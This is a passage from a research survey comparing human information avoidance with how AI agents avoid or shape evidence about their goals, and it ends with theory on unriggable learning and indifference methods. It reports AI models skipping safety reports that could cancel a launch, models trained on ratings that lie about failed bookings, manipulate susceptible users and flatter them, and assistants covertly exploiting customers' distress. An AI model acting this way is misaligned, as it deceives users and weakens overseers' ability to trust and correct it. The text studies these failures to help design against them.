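In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) gave the participant's payment to a third person. The payoffs and the button for revealing information stayed the same, but the participant was now choosing how much two strangers would receive. She could look and then do whatever seemed fairest without losing any money herself. If she still didn't look, something other than protecting her own payment must explain it.

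They ran three studies online, with a tenth of the usual payments, and a fourth with students at the University of Pennsylvania for the original amounts:

| Study | Avoided information when their own money was at stake | Avoided it when choosing for two strangers | Share of avoidance due to image concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (online) | 67% | 54% | 19% |
| 2 (online) | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| 3 (online) | 65% | 51% | 22% |
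| 4 (students) | 62% | 41% | 34% |

The last column shows the difference between the two rates as a share of the first. It suggests that people use ignorance to protect their self-image, but that most of the ignorance in this game has other causes. The older method, which compared how many people avoided the information with how many were selfish when fully informed, would have put the share at 51–56% in the online studies. A later version of the paper, *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023), has 6,421 participants and again finds a smaller role for image concerns than one might have expected.

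Exley and Kessler also looked for other causes by changing the payments so that helping one person never hurt the other. Even without a painful trade-off, 43–47% of participants didn't look at the information. Making participants say whether they wanted it before choosing a payment lowered the rate from 47% to 25% when one of the payments was their own, and from 45% to 20% when neither was. Image concerns could hardly explain that drop, because the participants' own payment was the same whatever they did. Confusion and laziness are more likely explanations. Few participants were indifferent to the recipient, since over 90% chose the better option for her when they knew which one it was and it cost nobody anything.

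The method assumes that people choosing between two strangers have no special reasons to stay ignorant. If they do, subtracting their rate of ignorance makes image concerns look too small. The experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues can test this assumption because the same people faced several situations. Over ten days, 878 participants recruited online made three kinds of choices: between money for themselves and money for a charity, between a fair and an efficient way to divide money between two charities, and between two payments to charities, one of which was plainly better. They made each choice once with full information and once with some payoffs hidden.

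| Situation | Stayed ignorant | Change in choices when ignorance was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Own money or a charity's | 22.5% | 12.1 points more selfish |
| Fairness or efficiency between charities | 20.4% | 12.5 points more efficient |
| One option plainly better for charity | 13.5% | 5.7 points more often the worse option |

People stayed ignorant roughly as often when they had to choose between fairness and efficiency as when their own money was involved. Some may dislike making trade-offs. But 16% of those who ever stayed ignorant did so only when choosing between fairness and efficiency, and these people were unusually generous. They might have been leaving a hard choice to chance, which is the kind of special reason that Exley and Kessler's method rules out.

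Of the ignorant choices that affected the participant's own money, 41% came from people who stayed ignorant only in that situation. About half of this group, accounting for 21% of the ignorant choices, had been generous when fully informed, which is consistent with using ignorance as an excuse. Another 33% came from people who stayed ignorant in all three situations, which looks more like inattention. A further 19% came from people who stayed ignorant in both situations that involved a trade-off. By Exley and Kessler's method, the share due to image concerns in the same data would be only 9%.

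These categories are rough. A participant distracted only during the choice about her own money would look like an excuse-seeker. The 43% of that group who were selfish even when fully informed might also have wanted to avoid feeling bad, although they had no need to change their choice. Participants also looked more often as the study went on, and the hidden version of the situation with a plainly better option always came last, so the low rate of 13.5% may understate earlier inattention.

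The best guess from these experiments is that between a fifth and a third of the ignorance in the standard game is a way of getting an excuse. Other evidence makes a much lower estimate hard to defend. *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance* (Serra-Garcia and Szech, 2019) found that people would pay to stay ignorant about a donation, even by comparison with morally neutral choices, which inattention can't explain. But demand for ignorance was sensitive to small incentives, with a sharp kink of about 50% where the incentive changed from slightly negative to slightly positive. This suggests that many people want an excuse only if it costs them almost nothing.

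### Do people avoid the information that would change them most?

It may be unclear what a dollar for a stranger means outside a laboratory, so researchers have also studied meat eating, since many people who eat meat care about animals. *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* (Epperson and Gerster, 2026) tested whether people avoid evidence about intensive farming and what happens when they receive it. The study combined a laboratory experiment with data on what people later bought in university canteens.

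An earlier version of the study appears in Epperson (2021), *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*. It measured how much each participant would pay to get or avoid the information. About 30% preferred to avoid it. Receiving the information made participants about 12 percentage points less likely to choose meat in the laboratory and 6 to 9 points less likely in the canteens.

The people who wanted to avoid the information responded to it particularly strongly. The 2021 version calls the evidence for this suggestive, while the published version states it as a main finding. This response counts against a simple explanation based on indifference or inattention, because people who don't care about animals should ignore the evidence when they get it. The avoiders seem to have known, at least roughly, that the information would affect them.

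People were therefore especially inclined to refuse information that would change what they did, which is the only kind that has value in Good's theorem. But the result doesn't prove that they wanted an excuse. They may have found the facts distressing, or expected that knowing them would mean giving up a pleasure. Any of these motives would lead people who are sensitive to the information to avoid it.

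The effect also disappeared within two weeks in the published version. If the information had permanently corrected a mistaken belief about farming, the effect would probably have lasted longer. The information might instead have drawn people's attention to something they already half knew, or people might have returned to old habits even though their beliefs hadn't changed back.

Grossman and Hua report that *Appetite for Ignorance* (Droz, Buechel and colleagues, 2025) found mixed evidence on whether eating meat causes people to avoid information about its harms. They add that conclusions in this area can depend on the details of an experiment's design.

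### Why the results vary so much

Grossman and Hua collected rates of ignorance from 14 published articles that used the wiggle room game. The overall rate was 45%, close to the 44% in the original study, but individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%. The basic result is therefore robust, but the amount of ignorance depends heavily on the setting.

The economic models would predict some of the variation. People look more often when information is cheaper or being fair costs them less, and less often under time pressure. They are also more willing to seek information when it is unlikely to make them feel obliged to act. In experiments where staying ignorant was the default, participants readily sought information once ignorance no longer served as an excuse, which is hard to explain by laziness alone.

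How an experiment presents the choice can matter just as much. Ignorance falls sharply when participants have to choose whether to look, and falls further when they see the information unless they decline it. One study found much less ignorance when participants decided whether to look on one screen and chose the payment on another, but a second study found almost no difference. Researchers have also seen large changes after minor edits to the wording. Requiring a choice could reduce ignorance by making people notice the option to look or by making ignorance a less believable excuse, so these results don't settle which explanation is right.

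Beliefs about other people matter too. In *I Didn't Know Either* (Hua, 2025), participants first predicted what others would do in a version of the game. Grossman and Hua report that asking for such predictions greatly reduced ignorance, for reasons that remain unclear. In the simple model of self-image above, ignorance loses its value as an excuse if people come to think that mostly selfish people use it. But thinking about others may simply make participants pay more attention.

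Grossman and Hua cite null results for the effect with Norwegian participants, with donations, and in situations that depended on trust. They also describe a few people who avoided information about their own payoffs in order to be generous. Such a person might be tempted to keep the money if she knew how much generosity would cost her, so she does better not to find out. This is the kind of ignorance Carrillo and Mariotti describe, and it shows that avoiding information isn't always selfish. It is rare, though, and often disappears after small changes to the experiment.

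### What carries over to an agent that is learning its goal?

The logic of these models can apply to a value-learning agent even if it feels no guilt, dread or shame. In the self-image example, taking the $6 is worth 5.7 to a participant who hasn't looked and 4.5 to one who knows that it hurts the recipient. In the sophisticated version of Cake or Death, causing three deaths is worth 1.5 if the agent hasn't asked and 0 after it hears "cake". In both cases, finding out can lower the value of the same act, which gives the participant and the agent a reason to avoid looking.

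The participant already accepts that taking the money at the recipient's expense would be unfair, and the recipient gets $1 whether or not the participant knows it. The participant can therefore be wrong by her own standards, whereas the agent in Cake or Death does nothing wrong by the standards of its own learning rule. An experimenter can count the recipient's money to measure the harm done by the participant's ignorance, but needs a standard from outside the learning rule to say that the agent has gone wrong. Armstrong and colleagues used such a standard when they scored their simulated child by the mother's answer.

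Participants in the experiments avoid facts about the consequences of their actions, such as what the recipient will get or how farm animals live. They aren't usually trying to find out whether fairness matters. The housekeeping machine would be in a comparable position if it knew that the couple wanted to keep an important document but didn't know whether tidying the papers would lose it. The experiments are weaker evidence about an agent that first has to ask what the couple want.

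Shifting preferences come closer to the naive version of Cake or Death. Like the woman who refuses the test before the party, the naive agent avoids an answer that would lead its later self to act against its present preferences. She could safely take the test if she could commit to drinking only when the probability of harm was below 0.4. A machine that bound its later self to its present values could also safely receive any answer, but it would no longer learn what the couple want, which was the purpose of the design.

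An agent that values only outcomes in the world has no direct counterpart to people's painful and pleasant beliefs. Designers could create a counterpart by rewarding the agent for learning its values. Armstrong noted that this reward might lead the agent to avoid people whose opinions would make it less sure of those values.

The 40% figure doesn't carry over to machines, since it varies widely even among people and depends on where a button is and what happens if nobody clicks it. The experimental method is more useful. If an agent fails to ask a question whose answer could make its task harder, researchers can follow Exley and Kessler and offer it a second question that is just as visible and informative but whose answer wouldn't make the task harder. They can then see whether it asks the second question more often. Researchers testing current AI models need this comparison too. If the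 agent ignores both questions equally often, it most likely isn't paying attention to either.

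## Do current AI systems avoid or shape evidence about what is wanted?

Current AI systems often fail to look for useful evidence, but there is little sign that they avoid it because they expect an unwelcome answer. There are stronger signs that they shape evidence. When researchers train language models on users' ratings, the models learn to earn good ratings by flattering and deceiving users, which makes the ratings a worse guide to what users want.

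### Looking for problems before a launch

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested whether four models would look for safety problems before acting, an idea taken from the experiments on willful ignorance in people. In one scenario, the model plays a clinical director who must decide whether to launch an AI system for emergency triage. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150, and cancelling earns 0. The model can request a validation report first or launch at once without it. The prompt gives the chance that such a report reveals a problem, how serious these problems usually are, and how many points the model loses by requesting one. After reading the report, the model can halt, launch anyway, or launch with a partial fix.

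Tafveez built 900 scenarios by combining five professional settings with different probabilities, severities, prices and descriptions of the evidence, and ran each model five times on each scenario. When the prompt offered a named report, the models asked for it in these shares of runs:

| Model | All runs | Negligible problems | Severe problems | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
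|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | Near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

We can compare the models' behavior with what Good's theorem implies they should do. Suppose a launch fails exactly when there is a problem. Reading the report first then saves 150 points whenever a problem exists, so the report is worth an average of 15 points if the chance of a problem is 10% and 105 points if it is 70%. If the problem would do no harm, the report is worth nothing. The models were therefore right to look more often when problems were severe and less often when looking used up more points, as they generally did. But they should have responded much more strongly to the probability of a problem.

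The models' response was weak but in the right direction. They generally looked more often when bad news was more likely, whereas an agent trying to avoid bad news would look less often. When they found a problem serious enough to require a halt, they halted 88–100% of the time. But in most of these scenarios, a model that found a problem was still free to launch, so it had no strong reason to avoid finding one.

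### When bad news can cancel the project

In a second experiment, with 50 scenarios, Tafveez varied the consequences of looking. In one version, the model could use its findings in any way. In another, it had to fix any problem it found before the launch, which might delay or cancel the project. In a third, it had no such duty but lost 60 points for looking.

| Model | Free, no duty to act | Free, but a finding may cancel the project | Costs 60 points, no duty to act |
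|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% |

o3 always looked when looking was free and it could ignore the findings, but it looked only 40% of the time when a finding might cancel the project. When Tafveez kept the duty to fix problems but removed the mention of delay and cancellation, the rate rose to 86%. The threat to the launch therefore seems to have deterred o3 more than the duty itself. This is the clearest sign in the study of a model avoiding evidence that could forbid the easier course.

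Under the game's rules, o3 may have been right not to look. Savage's argument for free evidence assumes that the person can ignore it, but here a model that looks loses that freedom. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a minor problem, and launching with the problem would still be worth 75 points on average. If finding the problem would force the model to cancel, looking lowers its expected score by 30 points. A model that maximizes its points should refuse to look, even though the patients might prefer that it look.

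The other models showed little or none of this. When models lost 60 points for looking, adding the duty and the threat of cancellation raised how often GPT-5.5 looked from 33% to 55%, and how often Opus 4.8 looked from 72% to 96%. Tafveez suggests that the duty may make looking seem like standard procedure. The percentages don't describe the models' behavior in general, because the 50 scenarios included some in which models had already tended not to look. Tafveez also didn't report whether o3 looked less often as a forced cancellation became more likely, which would be the most direct test of avoidance.

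The models' explanations don't reliably show why they skipped evidence. Another model classified the explanations and found none that gave the usefulness of not knowing as a reason. But the explanations often omitted what had changed the models' decisions. In a set of close cases, replacing a vague offer of background records with the possibility of finding a named report changed 48–80% of decisions, but the models mentioned the replacement in only 20–68% of their explanations.

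### Overlooking evidence that would help

An agent can also miss evidence that it has good reason to want. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete task solutions where AI agents would come across them. For command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. For everyday tasks such as managing email, it was a command whose documentation said that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

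| Type of task | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Fixing software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks in apps | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The solution could only make these agents' work easier, so they had no reason to avoid it. Engländer and colleagues had a model read the reasoning of two of the agents in runs where they saw the solution but didn't use it. In at least 94% of these runs, the agent either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and moved on. It said that it preferred its own approach in at most 5% of cases, and it never expressed suspicion, which suggests that it didn't take the solution for a trap or think that using it would be cheating.

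Tafveez found that reasoning text can leave things out, but other results also suggest inattention. When Engländer and colleagues asked one agent, gpt-oss-120b, to reflect on what it had just seen, it used the solution in 53% of command-line runs, up from 37%. Giving it a larger reasoning budget raised the rate from 11% to 37%. An agent that was deliberately avoiding the solution would have no obvious reason to use it more after thinking longer. Stronger agents than those in this study were available, and they may overlook less.

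*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that current agents sample their actions at random from what their training makes likely, rather than exploring out of curiosity. It defines a curious agent as one that predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions and investigates where it expects those predictions to improve. Extra randomness doesn't seem to help, since Engländer and colleagues found that varying the randomness of an agent's output had almost no effect on how often it used the solutions.

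The same failure occurs when the missing information is the task itself. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), agents received an unreadable placeholder instead of a task description. They could ask what the task was, but some acted without asking, sometimes after noting in their reasoning that the description was missing. Nothing suggested that the answer would be unwelcome, so it is hard to see this as avoidance.

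### What would separate avoidance from inattention?

A good start in testing for avoidance is the comparison economists use for people, between a question whose answer could make the task harder and one whose answer can't. But an agent may also neglect a question because the answer is unlikely to change its decision. The two questions should therefore be equally valuable for achieving what the person wants, take equal effort to ask, and be equally visible to the agent.

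Researchers should then vary how likely the answer is to be unwelcome, and whether the agent has to obey it. Neither change should affect how often an inattentive agent asks. An agent that avoids bad news should ask less often as bad news becomes more likely, and o3's results suggest that this would happen mainly when the answer is binding. It would also help to compare agents that must choose whether to ask with agents that have to think of asking themselves, as they often do outside a test. Tafveez's prompts required a choice, which may explain why all four models always looked when looking was free and had no consequences.

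Researchers could also test for the incentive in Cake or Death by varying how they score the agent. Suppose the housekeeping machine can ask whether the couple want the papers sorted by date, which would be slow work. In one version, it loses points for leaving the papers unsorted if the couple want them sorted, whether or not it asked. In the other, it loses points only if it asked and then disobeyed. A machine that understood the scoring would have a reason to ask in the first version and to stay silent in the second. If it asked equally often in both, we would have no evidence that it was avoiding the answer.

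### Training on users' ratings

In studies of shaping, the evidence is usually a rating. Developers treat a thumbs-up as a sign that a reply gave the user what she wanted, but the reply can also influence the rating in other ways. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a language model learns from such ratings.

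They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, the simulated users' ratings determined the best and worst sixteenth. Williams and colleagues trained the model to produce more replies like the best and fewer like the worst, then repeated the process. Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful behavior in all four of their settings:

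- When users described a temptation such as drinking or theft and wanted encouragement, the model gave it.
- When a booking tool failed, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded, or discouraged the user from making the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model left out the risks, because users who went ahead gave better ratings later in the conversation.
- When users asked about politics, the model agreed with even their most extreme views.

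The second and third cases are the clearest examples of shaping evidence. A user who believes the lie about her booking gives a good rating for a ticket that doesn't exist, and a user who follows the bad advice rates the model differently because of what it persuaded him to do. In the first and fourth cases, the users mostly wanted agreement from the start, so the model didn't have to change what they would reward. It gave them what they wanted, which was often bad for them.

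Williams and colleagues then changed the first setting so that only some users responded well to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to give it to them and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It could recognize these users from character notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

Being rare doesn't protect susceptible users if the model can tell who they probably are. Suppose a susceptible user would rate a harmful reply 9 and an honest reply 3, while anyone else would rate the harmful reply 2 and the honest reply 7. The harmful reply has the higher expected rating only if the chance that the user is susceptible is above about 45%. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model can't tell who they are, the honest reply has the higher expected rating for every user. But if the notes raise the chance to 90% for one user,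 the harmful reply has the higher expected rating for that user.

The model can also learn to use a clue unrelated to gullibility. In further tests, half the users were susceptible. When the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, red for susceptible users and blue for the others, the model learned to use the color. When nothing distinguished the users at the start, it had to rely on the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

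### Remedies with mixed effects

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so those scores overstated how much safer the model had become.

They also tried four versions of a filter in which GPT-4o-mini, another language model, removed harmful conversations before each round of training. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

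Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original model. Such tests are unlikely to include the clues that trigger the harmful replies.

### Later studies and a real case

Williams and colleagues found similar behavior in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. In the same setting, Llama's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people,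 who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 56% of comparisons.

The models in these experiments could see who or what they were writing about, but a model often can't tell what a particular user wants. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame in a dispute. Before training, the model told 34% of the people the forum had judged at fault that they were not in the wrong. This rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of training users who wanted validation.

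The trained model could still distinguish people who were at fault from those who were not, but it became more likely to reassure both. Asking for honesty made little difference. When people at fault asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, training still raised the rate of reassurance by 11 points, compared with 13 for people who made no request. Such a request is explicit evidence of what the person wants, and the model gets it without having to ask, but even the original model barely responded to it.

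When Zhang and colleagues instead told the model during training what each user wanted, it reassured at least 96% of people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Targeting therefore seems to depend on whether the model can tell users apart. Zhang and colleagues also tried penalizing undeserved reassurance, but they don't recommend it because the results varied so much between training runs.

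Something similar happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test results were good and users in a small trial liked it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

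Simulated users may also be a poor guide to the size of the effect. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that models were more sycophantic than the real people they talked to, but less sycophantic than simulated users. Real users and models also became more sycophantic in response to each other, whereas models became less sycophantic when simulated users became more so. Experiments with simulated users could therefore be misleading about how sycophancy develops over a long conversation.

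Newer models can exploit what people reveal about themselves when following instructions to promote something. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) secretly told 15 models acting as customer assistants to promote an option that they would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen promoted it, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve used a customer's distress or money troubles as a reason to choose the option. For example, one told a customer who was short of money to take a $150 travel voucher instead of a $420 refund. The models didn't learn this behavior from customers' feedback, so the study doesn't show that they would shape evidence about their own goal.

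### How feedback can do this without a belief about a goal

None of these experiments shows a language model acting to change the probabilities of its candidate objectives, as a value-learning agent might. Tafveez's models received a fixed scoring rule, and most of the agents that overlooked solutions had a clear task. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the training always favored high ratings, whatever the users needed. The assistants that calculate whether to ask the user a question come closer to this behavior, but they treat the user's wishes as settled.

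Training on feedback can produce similar behavior in a simpler way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze a standard form of training that raises a model's reward while keeping it close to its original behavior. In the ideal case, the result is:

> New probability of a reply = original probability × e^(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

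β measures how strongly the training favors reward. Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and that agreement earns 1 more unit of reward than a correction. After training, the model will agree 54% of the time if β is 1 and 76% if β is 2. The formula has no term for a belief about what the user wants. If people rate agreement more highly than correction, a model that sometimes agrees will agree more often after training.

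By the same arithmetic, training could make a model ask fewer questions. Suppose that before training it asks for clarification in 40% of unclear conversations, but users give 1 more unit of reward for an immediate answer than for a question. With β equal to 1, it will ask only 20% of the time after training. An observer might think it was avoiding users' answers, even if users just found the questions tiresome.

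The theory fits better if we treat the model and its training procedure together as the learner. The procedure uses ratings as evidence of what users want, and the model's replies affect those ratings. A successful lie about a booking earns a high rating whether or not the user got her ticket. Similarly, the robot that left Alice only an apple would have concluded that she liked apples whether or not she did. This resembles a riggable learning process, but it requires no foresight, because training only strengthens replies that the model has already tried. The simulated child with two parents also learned by trial and error, but it kept track of which career was the correct objective, and its reward depended on that.

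The models' own reasoning doesn't show which description is right. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes described manipulating the user for the user's own benefit. But this reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply. A more direct test would be to convince a trained model that ratings no longer count. If it had been flattering people because it expected good ratings, it should stop, whereas a habit from training would probably persist until someone retrained the model.

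## Which constraints restore honest inquiry?

An agent inquires honestly about its goal if it asks questions when the answers would help it act well, and doesn't choose them to end up with a more convenient goal. In theory, designers can achieve this by tying the correct objective to facts the agent can't change, but they must pick the right facts and give the agent a good model of them. Other proposals are easier to build, but several work by making the agent indifferent to what it learns.

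We can judge each proposal by whether it removes the motive to steer what the agent learns, keeps the motive to ask, leaves the agent with the right objective, and can be built. Passing one or two of these tests is easy. An agent that ignores every answer has no motive to steer, and an agent that finds out what the couple want and does the opposite will ask eagerly and honestly.

### Three versions of one condition

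Van Fraassen's reflection principle, conservation of expected ethics and unriggability all require that something the agent expects to hold later should equal what it holds now. They differ in what has to stay the same:

| Condition | What stays the same on average | What it has to withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection, in its probabilistic form | The probability of any claim | New evidence |
| Conservation of expected ethics | The probability that each objective is correct | Every available action |
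| Unriggability | The average of the candidate objectives | Every policy, from every point in the history |

Conditionalization guarantees only the first condition. Designers have to impose the other two.

Unriggability is looser than conservation of expected ethics because it requires only that the average objective stay the same, not the probability of each objective. Suppose asking the mother gives each career an even chance of being the correct objective, while asking the father makes an equal mixture of the two correct for certain. The average objective is the same either way, so the process is unriggable, even though asking the father instead of the mother lowers the probability of the pure banker objective from one half to zero.

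Neither condition stops the chess player from swapping its objectives before the coin toss. Armstrong's stronger condition, which must hold given any fact h, does stop it. Let h be the fact that the coin lands heads, so that the agent plays white:

| Probability that the objective is for white to win | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves the objectives alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
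| The agent swaps them | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The averages match, which is all the unconditional versions require. But given heads, the probability is 1 without the swap and 0 with it, and these can't both equal the present probability. The stronger condition therefore excludes this learning rule. The coin is a suitable fact because it lands the same way whether or not the agent swaps.

Unriggability would also rule out the swap if the agent saw the coin before deciding, because it must hold at every point in the history. The stronger condition applies the same check to facts the agent hasn't yet observed. In the strongest case, h describes the whole environment, including what each person would say if asked. The condition then requires each objective to have a single probability in each environment, whatever the agent does, which makes the learning process uninfluenceable.

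An agent that meets the stronger condition passes the first two tests. The condition doesn't help with the third, because the agent that does the opposite of what the couple want also meets it.

### Correcting a riggable process by arithmetic

Designers can make any riggable process unriggable by adding a correction to the objective. In the construction that *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives, they first choose a default policy and work out the average objective it would lead to. After each action, they add whatever is needed to restore that average:

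> Corrected objective = learned objective + [ average objective expected before the action − average objective expected after it ]

If the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child could choose an objective by choosing which parent to ask. When the default is to ask the mother, the correction for asking the father is the banker objective minus the doctor objective. Adding this correction to the doctor objective gives the banker objective, so the child gains nothing by choosing a parent.

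The results are worse when the answer is uncertain. Suppose the housekeeping machine treats tidying as correct by default, when it asks nobody, and otherwise adopts the wife's answer, which is equally likely to be "tidy" or "leave them". If she says "tidy", the corrected objective is 1.5 × tidying − 0.5 × leaving the papers alone. If she says "leave them", it is an equal mixture of the two. These objectives average out to tidying, as the condition requires, but neither is what she asked for. The method is easy to state and removes the motive to change the average objective, but it fails the third test even when the wife answers honestly.

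### Learning what the default would have taught

A better use of a default policy is to have the agent learn about what would have happened under it. The agent with the envelope could choose its own objective by writing the note itself. Suppose we instead tell it to follow the note that someone would have written if we had never turned it on. The agent can still write a note, but that note is no evidence of what the other one would have contained.

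*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* turns this into a general recipe. Take any learning process ρ and any default policy π. For each environment μ, imagine running the default there, and apply the original learning rule to the histories that would result:

> P(R given μ) = the sum over complete histories h of P(h given π and μ) × P(R given h, ρ)

This fixes the probability of each objective R in each environment, so the new process is uninfluenceable. The agent never has to carry out the default policy. It uses its actual observations to work out which environment it is in, and therefore what it would have learned by following that policy.

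Suppose the housekeeping machine's default is to ask the wife. If the machine already knows that she would say "tidy", it tidies at once, and asking the husband can't make any other objective correct. If it thinks her two possible answers are equally likely, it should ask her, and her answer is worth 2, like the perfect test in the first worked example. It might also ask the husband, but his answer would count only as evidence of what she would say. The counterfactual agent in the gridworld with two parents used the same construction.

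The machine's behavior now depends on the default. If the default is to ask the husband, the machine will serve him. If it is to ask nobody, and the original rule gives each objective a probability of one half when nobody answers, that probability stays at one half in every environment. The machine then gains nothing by asking, and it cleans the kitchen forever. To pass the second and third tests, the default must be to ask the right people good questions without influencing their answers, so the designers must already know a fair amount about honest inquiry.

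### A robot that hands out wristbands

The default has to be a good way to gather evidence, but it can be a bad way to behave. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this with a robot at a concert venue. Half the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and their appearance correctly indicates whether they are two-thirds of the time. At the door, the robot can give someone a wristband that says they are an adult, withhold it, or check their ID, which loses the robot 1 point for the inconvenience. If the robot doesn't check, there is a 1% chance that a human will, and the robot then loses 1 point if it was wrong. Later, the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

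The robot's best policy under these rules is to give everyone a wristband, creating the evidence it will later rely on, and then sell everyone a drink. This earns an average of 0.99 points, while going by appearance at the door earns only about 0.50.

Armstrong and O'Rourke change the rule for drinks to depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot can't affect that, because it depends only on the person's age. The robot now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The default policy, which checks every ID and then serves drinks at random, would earn an average of −1 if the robot actually followed it.

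The robot still never checks an ID. Checking would raise its average score at the bar by about 1/3, from about 1/6 to 1/2, but it would lose 1 point for the inconvenience. As a result, about a third of the people it serves are under age. The robot would check if the penalty were below about 1/3, so it isn't avoiding the truth. The designers set the penalty too high, and none of these conditions would correct that.

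### Who is in control?

A purely hypothetical standard gives people no actual control. If the wife sees the tidied desk and changes her mind, the machine may keep following what she would have said under the default. Everitt and colleagues likewise warn that such an agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it in the hypothetical case.

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a second construction to restore some control. The robot scores only when it serves a customer whose ID a human has checked, with 1 point for an adult and −1 for a minor. The robot can't change who gets checked or how old they are, and it usually can't tell whether a check has happened, so it has to treat every customer as if one might have. What the human finds now matters in the real world. The method works only while the robot is unsure whether a customer has been checked. If it learned that nobody had checked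 a customer, it would no longer care whether that person got a drink.

Both constructions also need a good causal model. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model, and point out that if its estimate differs, designers have to build the constraint from the agent's estimate. Otherwise, the robot could still see a way to shift the event. But if the estimate is wrong, the robot will sincerely pursue a wrong idea of what the default would have taught it, and nobody can run the hypothetical case to check. Everitt and colleagues think an agent can learn to predict that case if the process that produces people's instructions is stable and works the same way in the actual and hypothetical cases. That seems reasonable for a concert on one evening, but much less safe after years in which the agent has changed the lives of the people whose answers it is trying to predict.

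### Paying the agent not to care

Indifference methods let people change the agent's objective directly, and compensate the agent so that it neither gains nor loses from the change. The idea began as a way to build an off button that an AI would have no reason to disable, and Armstrong adapted it to changes in values.

Suppose the agent currently maximizes u, and a signal will tell it to maximize v. The signal passes through a random process that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. When the change happens, the agent's utility becomes:

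> v − E(v given that the change happens) + E(u given that the signal is blocked)

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to gain under its new objective, and the third adds what it would have expected to gain under the old one. In expectation, the second term cancels v, leaving the agent with what it would have had without the change. After the change, the two expectations are constants, so the agent maximizes v.

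In Cake or Death, let u be the agent's even mixture of the two objectives, by which causing three deaths is worth 1.5. These are the values of asking and not asking:

| What the agent does | Value without compensation | Value with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Asks, certain to hear "cake" | 1 | 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Asks, with "cake" and "death" equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |

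Compensation passes the first test but fails the second. It removes the loss of 0.5 that made the agent avoid an unwelcome answer, and it also removes the gain of 0.5 that made an honest question worth asking. Every answer now leaves the agent with 1.5, so even the slightest penalty for asking will make it act without asking, and it will then cause three deaths.

Designers could add a separate reward for asking. Armstrong accepts that this would upset the balance, but says designers could estimate its effect precisely. A bonus of 0.1 would make the agent ask whenever asking would otherwise lower its expected reward by less than 0.1. But the bonus would be the same for a question about the colour of the icing as for a question about whether to kill anyone, even though information is more valuable when more is at stake.

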